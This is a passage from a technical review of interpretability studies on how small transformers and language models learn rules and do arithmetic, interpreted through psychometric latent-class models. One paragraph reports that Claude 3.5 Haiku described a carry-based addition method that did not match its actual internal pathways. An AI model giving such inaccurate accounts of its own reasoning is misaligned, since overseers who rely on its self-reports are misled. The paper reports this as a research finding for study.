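Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores form two clear peaks only when they exclude the unstable runs. Excluding those runs makes the population look more discrete than it is, because it removes many of the runs that fit neither class. The two peaks are still a real finding, since a stable run could in principle settle at 50%, and none of those trained on varied sentences did.

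### Two peaks in the scores

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained for twice as long and used 80 seeds for each setting. When 90% of the copying examples favoured the hierarchical rule, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. When only 10% did, scores were either near 0% or between 80% and 100%, depending on the seed.

Two peaks in the scores do not prove that the models fall into two groups internally, as McClelland's balance-scale network had shown. Suppose that two models choose between "does" and "doesn't" on every item, and that one always gives the right word a probability of 0.49 and the other 0.51. If each picks the more likely word, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, although they are almost the same.

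Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the loss, which depends on the probabilities themselves. It would be about 0.71 and 0.67 for the two models with probabilities near 50%. If the trained models differed only in this way, their losses would form a single peak. But the losses of the six-layer models had more than one peak. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest single-peaked one, confirmed this. This is good evidence for distinct outcomes, though it doesn't show what computation produces them.

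The three-layer models' scores had a single peak at about 70%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models were too small to learn either rule systematically.

### Runs that belong to neither class

A mixture model might handle such a run badly. Suppose an analyst has fitted two equally common classes, a hierarchical class with a 95% chance of success on each diagnostic item and a linear class with a 5% chance. A new model then gets 14 of 20 items right. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of the hierarchical class by 19, and each wrong one divides them by 19, so the odds become 19⁸, or about 17 billion to one. Yet a real member of the hierarchical class would make six or more errors only about three times in 10,000, and the membership probability is close to 1 because the linear class fits the answers even worse.

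If the population contains many models like this, adding a third class will probably improve the fit. The analyst could miss a few of them without checking how well each respondent's answers fit the assigned class.

Some of Qin's runs fit neither rule for another reason. When the copying examples contained fewer than five distinct sentence structures, the runs were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to the structures they had seen. Their total scores therefore depended on which structures the test contained. An analyst who recorded the structure of each item could recognise this pattern as a separate class, but one who saw only a total score of 60% could not easily tell such a run from one that was swinging between the two rules.

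### Comparing the classes with attention patterns

Of these studies, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) come closest to the full comparison in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They analysed 79 question-formation models that differed essentially only in seed. From the models' outputs on the diagnostic sentences, they found one cluster that followed the linear rule and one that followed the hierarchical rule. They used a method that maps models with similar answers close together, not a mixture item response model.

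They then looked inside the models while these processed ordinary sentences, on which both rules agree. In many models, at least one attention head in the first three layers focused on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues counted a head if it gave this word more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of the sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. They report that 76% of the models with the head scored above 50% on the diagnostic sentences, and that 85% of the models that scored above 50% had the head. These figures imply the following counts:

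| | Mostly hierarchical | Mostly linear |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

The head is informative about the class, since 76% of models with it are hierarchical, compared with 40% of models without it. But using the head to predict the class gives only a modest gain. It classifies 57 of the 79 models correctly, compared with 53 if every model is called hierarchical.

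When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ablated these heads in all 59 models, the average diagnostic score changed by less than one percentage point, and the ordinary scores stayed perfect. The heads seem to indicate which rule a model learned rather than form part of the mechanism it depends on, although the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

The same team also trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. In the training data, a model could get the right answer either by checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but is not properly nested.

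Two kinds of attention head that track nesting errors were common in models that followed the nesting rule. Ablating one kind made models follow the rule less closely, as expected, but ablating the other made them follow it more closely. A researcher who matched classes to heads by correlation alone would have wrongly concluded that both helped models follow the rule. The ablations hardly affected answers to ordinary strings, so researchers who want to find the mechanism behind a class should ablate components while the model answers diagnostic items.

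Li, Kaufmann and colleagues interpret their clusters as evidence that rule-following is categorical. The bracket results only partly support this. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on every diagnostic string, but only three followed the nesting rule on every one. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time.

### Both rules inside one model

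A class label also suggests that a model which follows one rule does not contain the other. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* by pruning question-formation models. They attached a gate to each of a model's 48 attention heads and searched for a combination of open and closed gates that produced a chosen behaviour. The original weights stayed the same, so the search could only switch heads off.

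They pruned the same partly trained model in three ways, each with a different goal:

| Goal of the pruning | Score on diagnostic sentences |
|---|---|
| None (full model) | 30% |
| Do well on the training data | 23% |
| Do well on 100 diagnostic sentences | 100% |
| Do well on the training data and badly on the 100 diagnostic sentences | 0% |

The last of these subnetworks (the parts of the model that remain after pruning) still scored 100% on ordinary sentences, so it behaved exactly like the linear rule. The one above it behaved like the hierarchical rule. The full model, which scored 30%, contained both subnetworks.

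Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning at regular intervals during training. They could find the linear subnetwork after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. They could find both for most of the rest of training, even as the full models moved towards the hierarchical rule. They describe the two subnetworks as competing to determine the model's answer.

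The rules come from training on ambiguous data rather than from the pruning. Pruning could have created them, because the search used diagnostic sentences to choose among about 280 trillion combinations of the 48 gates. But Ahuja and colleagues found that pruning failed on networks with random weights. It also failed to find a linear subnetwork in models whose training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, even after they tried 128 search settings. The pruning does not show how much each subnetwork contributes to an answer when all the heads are on.

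In models with only one attention head per layer, pruning generally found neither subnetwork, although these models averaged about 70% on the diagnostic sentences. They may follow a third procedure, which a two-class psychometric model would not include.

A model that ends up at 100% may still contain a linear subnetwork that its answers don't reveal. A psychometrician would put the model in the hierarchical class, which would correctly describe its behaviour on this test. Under other conditions, a leftover mechanism might take over, and something similar seems to have happened in the bracket models.

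Eighteen of the one-layer bracket models gave nearly identical answers to the diagnostic strings, matching neither counting nor nesting. The models accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. About 55% of the diagnostic strings began with a closing bracket, so the models scored about 55%. The pattern of their answers reveals this simple heuristic, while the total score alone would look like guessing.

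The models cannot have relied on this heuristic for ordinary strings, because it would have classified all the valid strings correctly but only half of the invalid ones. That would give a score of 75%, and the models scored at least 99%. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. As evidence, they report that other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same heuristic during training. All 18 models had also trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the network does not need, and no one-layer model trained with the penalty ended up with the heuristic. Nobody has yet isolated the leftover circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

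Diagnostic items in general reveal a respondent's usual strategy only if the respondent solves them the same way as ordinary items. These 18 models solve the two differently, so the class inferred from the diagnostic strings is correct only for those strings.

### Rules that share components

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found in *The Heuristic Core* that strategies in BERT do not each have their own separate machinery, although the two subnetworks in a question-formation model might suggest that every strategy does. They trained a model on the same sentence-inference task that McCoy and colleagues used, and pruned it 12 times with different seeds. They pruned only to reproduce the full model's answers and did not use the diagnostic items.

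Subnetworks made by removing half of the model's components all scored within 3% of the full model on ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely on HANS. One got 41.4% of the subject-object swaps right and 18.0% of the "if" items, in which the second sentence repeats a clause that follows "if" in the first. Another got 19.5% of the swaps and 50.2% of the "if" items right. So subnetworks of a single trained model can differ as Juneja's two groups do, with each doing better on a different heuristic's items.

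When Bhaskar and colleagues removed 70% of the components, the subnetworks still scored about 75% on ordinary pairs but failed nearly all the diagnostic items, behaving like models that use only the heuristics. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork at both levels of pruning, which would almost never happen by chance. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, as the lexical-overlap heuristic requires.

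Removing some of these nine heads made the full model rely more on the heuristic, when it should have relied on it less if the heads only implemented the heuristic. Ablating one of them cut the full model's score on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, and ablating three together cut it to 3.6%. The score on ordinary pairs fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The model had apparently learned to handle syntax by adding heads that use the output of the heuristic ones. This is consistent with the course of training, since Bhaskar and colleagues needed larger subnetworks to match the model on the diagnostic items as it began to generalise.

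In this model, the better strategy includes the worse one. A model could acquire the additional heads gradually and improve on some diagnostic items before others, which would help explain why Juneja and colleagues found a continuous relation within their groups. The result is compatible with Ahuja's, because competing subnetworks can share heads. The models also differ, since BERT was pretrained on a great deal of text before it learned sentence inference, while Ahuja's models were trained from scratch.

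### Two seeds with different circuits

The subnetworks in these studies come from pruning, which finds parts that are sufficient for a behaviour. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, instead ablated attention heads in full models to see which heads the models needed. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter transformer on children's stories six times, each with a different seed. Some of the texts included a secret code word that the model had to retrieve later in the text. All six models learned to do this, but the sets of heads that stood out were mostly different. Xu compared two of the models in detail.

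In the first model, the circuit was entirely in the first of eight layers. Ablating four heads there reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. The second model used the same four heads and four others in the last two layers. Its accuracy fell from 53% to 25% without the early heads and to 27% without the late ones. Ablating other heads in those late layers had almost no effect.

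The model with the broader circuit generalised better, scoring 66% on texts with more distance and more distractions between the code word and the question, compared with 33% for the other model. Xu presents this only as a correlation, and it is a weak one because, with two models, the one with the broader circuit would score higher half the time even if breadth made no difference. The scores also change a lot during training. The model with the narrow circuit got 94% of the harder items right after 800 steps and 22% after 4,000. Xu's account of the circuits is not fully consistent either. Xu states in a figure caption that ablating one seed's heads has no effect in another seed's model, but the results for the second model show a large effect.

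Xu describes the late heads as doing the same retrieval work as the early ones, so the two models would belong to the same strategy class if classes were defined by algorithm, but not if they were defined by circuit. A mixture model might still separate them by their answers if the harder items really are relatively easier for the model with the broader circuit. Xu could check this by comparing all six models at the same training step, with their circuits mapped in the same way.

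## How language models add numbers

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task from data that researchers designed for it. Large language models pick up addition while learning to predict ordinary text, and several teams have looked inside them to see how they add. Many simple rules seem to contribute to every answer, whereas a latent class model assumes that a respondent solves each item by one strategy.

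### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 solve short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers were small enough for each model to read and write them as single tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

Researchers found the circuit by patching in activity from unrelated problems, such as 21 + 17. In Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position of the prompt. There, the MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. An MLP layer is a row of neurons that processes each position separately.

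When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the circuit kept an average of 96% of the model's performance across the four operations. They measured performance by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit, so a circuit that gave the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one 20 would still score well. They also used only problems that the full model solves, so the 96% describes how the model gets answers right, and a psychometrician can learn little from it about the model's errors.

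Patching single neurons showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of this performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activity against the two numbers in the problem, and used its output connections to work out which answers it makes more likely. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or when the two numbers are equal.

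An automatic procedure then sorted the neurons into these types. For each neuron, it compared the problems to which the neuron contributed most with the problems that fit each type. A neuron counted as an example of each type for which the overlap exceeded 60%. The procedure found at least one type for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. People identified the types by looking at the plots, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

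One of these heuristics seldom determines an answer alone. Suppose three of them apply to 226 − 68. The first adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, the second to every answer from 140 to 160, and the third to every answer that ends in 8. The correct answer, 158, gets three points, and no other number gets more than two. Without the third heuristic, all the numbers from 150 to 160 would tie, and without the second, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

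To test the types, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time and gave the model 100 problems that matched the type and 100 that did not. For the type "the first number is even", 226 − 68 is a matching problem. Accuracy on matching problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and for most types it fell less on the other problems. The model still solved many matching problems because other heuristics supported the same answers. When they switched off neurons from several types that matched a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

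Llama 3 8B does not seem to use a different method when it fails. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also found no earlier method that the heuristics replaced during training. At the earlier stages of Pythia-6.9B's training that they examined, heuristics also present in the finished model already supplied an average of 79% of the total contribution from heuristics.

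### Numbers on a helix

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark give a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, these models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles:

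a → a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the whole representation a generalized helix. To test it, they gave GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activity at that number with what the helix formula predicts for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21. Substituting the real activity for the right number raised it by 8.34, and substituting the prediction of a polynomial formula with as many terms raised it by 3.09.

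In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices of the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock procedure for modular addition. Their experiments support the Clock less well than the helix, because they could not isolate the multiplication that the Clock requires, and a helix for the sum does not show how the network combined the angles.

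The helix helps to explain GPT-J's errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Numbers that differ by ten are at the same point on the three smaller circles. If each answer's score were the sum of its cosines on the four circles, the correct answer would score 4.00, an answer ten away 3.81 and an answer one away 1.12. A forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low, but only in sums whose units add up to ten or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors.

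### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel pathways. One adds "about 36" and "about 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses a memorised addition table for single digits to find that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

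The rough estimate can be wrong by up to four without changing the answer. If it fell below 90, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, so this method would also tend to make errors of exactly ten.

The table entry for 6 plus 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. It correctly predicted 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the founding. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

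When the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its internal activity on that sum showed the same two pathways as before, not the procedure it described. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. An analyst who relied on the model's explanation would put it in the wrong strategy class, and people's reports of their own strategies can cause the same error.

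Steps a model writes before it answers are different, because they become part of the input for the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 addition problems in which a fine-tuned model received its own earlier reasoning. It got 89% of the problems right with the complete text and 19% with the first two thirds. The paper also describes two attempts to manipulate the carry inside the network. Neither supported a simple account of how the network computes the carry, but the network may still contain information about it.

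### How far the accounts conflict

The three accounts divide the work of addition in much the same way:

| Account | Last digit of the sum | Size of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons | Neurons for particular remainders and digit patterns | Neurons for particular ranges |
| Helix | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Line and circle with period 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Memorised table of single digits | Rough estimate |

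*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the first two accounts as opposing explanations of how language models add, one based on an algorithm and the other on heuristics. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 could fit both. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the circle with period 10.

Researchers still disagree about how the neurons work together. In the helix account, the neurons build one representation of the sum, which later layers use. In the other, many separate neurons each add a little support for certain answers.

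In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. These neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a different period. Neurons that look like independent remainder heuristics can therefore build a shared representation.

The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To answer "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by patching activity from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, which made the model answer 14. When they patched from month questions that the model answers wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly and then chosen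 the wrong month. Scoring only the month would misclassify these as addition errors.

These neurons are probably not the whole mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal to steer the model's answers by changing the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly allows that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in one model for a related task.

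### Predicting which sums will fail

GPT-J and the Llama models write a small sum as one token. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit at a time from the left, so they must choose the hundreds digit before writing the tens or units. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that these models look only one digit ahead.

In 147 + 235, the tens digits add up to 7. A carry from the units raises this only to 8, so the answer begins with 3. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the units raises this to 10, so the answer is 402. Without that carry, it would begin with 3. A model that uses only the tens digits to work out the carry into the hundreds cannot determine whether the second answer begins with 3 or 4 and, on this hypothesis, picks one of the two at random.

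For a longer list of numbers, let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and m the largest carry that column could receive. The model then chooses between two values for the carry:

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + m)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With two numbers, m is 1 and the values differ only when t is 9. With four numbers, m is 3 and the values differ for nine of the 37 possible column sums, so the hypothesis predicts more errors. As the lists grew longer, Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy fell roughly as predicted.

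Baeumel and colleagues turned the hypothesis into diagnostic items, with 100 sums of each kind. The last three columns show how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 or more | Makes no difference | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
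| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma fail almost exclusively where the hypothesis predicts they will, but they are more accurate than it predicts. A rule that ignores the units cannot distinguish the last two kinds of sum, so it would average 50% across them, whichever digit it produced. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must use some information about the units.

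Baeumel and colleagues also report a close match on random sums, where they predict 97.4% accuracy for the first digit. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma reached 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common, while two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases. Correcting for this lowers the prediction to 95%, which is below Gemma's accuracy.

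Llama 3 8B made no errors on the difficult sums because it writes all three digits in one token. With six-digit numbers, it needs two tokens, and its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts two places to the right of that digit. A latent class analysis of the three-digit test would probably separate Llama 3 from Mistral and Gemma, while a suitable six-digit test might put all three in the same class. The classes would depend on how the models split numbers into tokens.

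The evidence for the lookahead comes from the models' answers and from probes, not from interventions on the carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence for a related claim, that models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Intervening on one group could change the model's prediction for the corresponding digit. This shows that the models compute digits partly independently, but it doesn't show how far ahead they look for a carry.

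### A carry that comes in degrees

A carry that the model estimates imprecisely would explain why Mistral and Gemma do better than guessing. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose such a mechanism for Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, which they tested on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define the carry potential of a column from the digit sums of the columns to its right:

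carry potential = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

The true carry is the potential rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9 and the units digits to 12, so the potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02 and the carry is 1. For 147 + 235, the potential is 0.82 and the carry is 0. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model works with the potential plus random noise, and makes an error when the noise pushes it across a whole number. In line with this, sums with a potential of about 0.9 lie closer to those with a carry of 1 in the last layer's activity than sums with a potential of about 0.1 do.

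The two hypotheses make different predictions for some three-digit sums. The table assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Sum | Carry potential | Errors with a one-digit lookahead | Errors with a noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 235 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% |
| 149 + 249 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |

With this much noise, a model would get about 72% of the hundreds digits right on Baeumel's two difficult kinds of sum, close to Mistral's 74%. Testing Mistral and Gemma on sums like 149 + 249 would show whether Wen and colleagues' mechanism applies to them too.

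Sums with a potential close to a whole number are hard for all models that differ only in the amount of noise. A mixture Rasch model would probably put these models in one latent class and give the less noisy ones higher ability estimates. A model that looks exactly one digit ahead would have a different order of difficulty, because 149 + 249 would be as easy for it as 147 + 235.

### Symbols, word problems and code

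Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons using bare equations, and a model might use different neurons when the same calculation appears in a word problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared equations, word problems and Python code in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three.

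Nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction remained when the researchers left these shared neurons intact and replaced the activity of the other neurons in those layers with averages. Ablating the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction failures and 80% to 85% of multiplication failures. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

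This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the result. The neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so copying their activity may just copy the finished answer. The original error could occur earlier, for instance if the model picks the wrong numbers out of a word problem. The experiment shows that these neurons represent answers in much the same way in all three formats.

The shared neurons do not always keep the same role. In Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the other operations, the share was between 20% and 25%. Many of the remaining neurons kept some of their types and changed others, so two formats can use the same neurons for slightly different heuristics.

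Naganna and colleagues also report how many of 2,520 multiplication problems each model solved:

| Model | Equations | Word problems | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

Word problems are easier than equations for the smallest model but harder for the other two. If a large population of models differed in this way, a mixture Rasch model could sort them into two strategy classes. Yet Naganna and colleagues found shared neurons in all three models, so the classes might differ in how they read the problem rather than in how they multiply.

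### Newer models

All the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the most recent model, Qwen3-4B, has only four billion parameters. No published study appears to show how a current frontier model adds numbers internally. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on sums of increasing length, but examined only their answers. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further ahead for carries.

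### What a latent class would mean

Latent class analysis treats strategies as alternatives. Even a statistical model that lets a child switch strategies between items normally assumes that one strategy produces each answer. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku violate this assumption because neither could produce the answer alone.

Suppose that, for 36 + 59, the rough pathway alone would give a random number from 90 to 99, and the last-digit pathway alone would give a random number from the 20 between 5 and 195 that end in 5. The rough pathway would be right 10% of the time and the last-digit pathway 5%. A respondent who used each pathway half of the time would be right 7.5% of the time, and no way of alternating between them could do better than 10%. A network that combines them is always right, because 95 is the only number from 90 to 99 that ends in 5.

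A latent class of such networks would therefore consist of networks whose heuristics have similar strengths and gaps, and different classes would not necessarily use different heuristics. Networks with a weak pathway for estimating the rough sum would tend to make errors of ten, while those with a weak last-digit pathway would tend to miss by one or two. An analyst could separate these two groups by the size of their errors, but pathway strength can vary by degrees, so the boundary might be arbitrary.

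Psychometricians also have models in which an item draws on several skills and each test-taker has some of them and lacks others. These would suit heuristic neurons better. The types found by Nikankin and colleagues could serve as the skills, and the list of problems matching each type would show which skills each item draws on. Researchers could make many copies of Llama 3 8B, switch off a different heuristic type in each, and check whether the statistical model identifies the missing type from the answers alone. They would need many problems of each type, because switching off a type leaves most answers to its matching problems correct.

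## Circuits that change from one prompt to the next

A language model might switch strategies from one prompt to the next, as Siegler's children did from one sum to the next. A mixture model that assigns each respondent to a single class cannot represent this switching, and researchers who average over many prompts to find a single circuit can easily miss it. Three 2026 studies compared circuits across different kinds of prompt and reached conflicting conclusions about what the differences mean.

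### How an average can hide several circuits

A common test case is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this name order ABBA, where A receives the object and B gives it. In the BABA order, the sentence begins "When John and Mary". GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, gets 98.8% of ABBA prompts and 99.6% of BABA prompts right, so a psychometrician can infer almost nothing about its strategies from its answers.

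To find a circuit, researchers often estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the answer on each prompt, average these estimates, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Suppose one connection has an effect of 1 only on ABBA prompts, another only on BABA prompts, and a third on both. With equal numbers of each type, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A circuit with all three connections reproduces every answer, but it does not show that the first two never contribute on the same prompt. A connection with an effect of 1 on one prompt in twenty and 0 on the rest would average 0.05 and probably be dropped.

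Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced such a merger on purpose. They mixed addition problems with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_full − M_empty)

M is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong answer. In the empty circuit, activity from a different prompt replaces all of the model's own activity. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Each circuit below contains 5% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B.

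| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit performs at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. But 70% of its connections appear in only one of the two specialised circuits, and 28% appear in both. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

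### One circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a circuit from a single run on a single prompt. They start with the components that directly affect the answer and work backwards. For each attention head, they find out why it attended to a particular word. Before normalisation, the head's attention from word d to word s is

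score = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the activity at the two words, u_k and v_k are a pair of directions fixed by the head's weights, and σ_k is the strength of that pair. The activity at a word is the sum of what earlier components wrote there. Franco and colleagues call one component's contribution along one direction a signal. They remove the most important signals, one at a time, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the researchers repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them. In GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits have 154 connections on average.

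The prompts came in 15 wordings and both name orders, with 100 examples of each combination, or 3,000 in all. Franco and colleagues traced those that the model answered correctly and measured the Jaccard distance between each pair of circuits:

distance = 1 − (signals in both circuits) / (signals in either circuit)

Two circuits with 150 signals each, 100 of them shared, have a distance of 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. A clustering method then repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

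In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed one group for each name order, ABBA and BABA, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording, with little grouping by name order. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the name orders separated only partly, and several groups mixed both name orders and different wordings.

In GPT-2 Small, attention head (9,9) moves the correct name to the end of the sentence whether that name comes first or second, but it receives different signals in each case. In BABA prompts, the correct name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and head (9,9) attends to the name with this mark. In ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, so this cue would not work, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. These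 descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them after looking at texts in which each signal was strong. The difference between the two orders does not depend on the descriptions, because the combined signals at the attending word point in partly opposite directions.

The groups in Pythia-160M are weaker evidence of different strategies. Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for prompts about people "working at" a place with one for prompts about people "commuting to" a place. The circuits were very similar, but one head had an additional function in the second, probably because that prompt contains the word "to" twice. The model seems to find the name the same way in both.

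Even GPT-2 Small may not use fully separate strategies for the two orders. When Rai and colleagues tested each connection's effect separately to find circuits, the ABBA circuit had a faithfulness of 0.87 on ABBA prompts but 0.54 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored 0.93 and 0.94, so it works for both orders. These results would make sense if the model used the general cues in both orders and added the second-item cue in BABA prompts.

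### Grouping examples without labels

Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. They then tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of circuits across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

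Rai and colleagues treat the seven cases in which two circuits each failed on the other's prompts as their best evidence of different mechanisms. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B read a list of eight objects and their boxes, then answered questions about the first or last box. On last-box questions, the first-box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.52, compared with 0.91 for the last-box circuit. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the first-box circuit. In all three models, the circuits for prompts with ordinary names and for prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y" also failed on each other's prompts.

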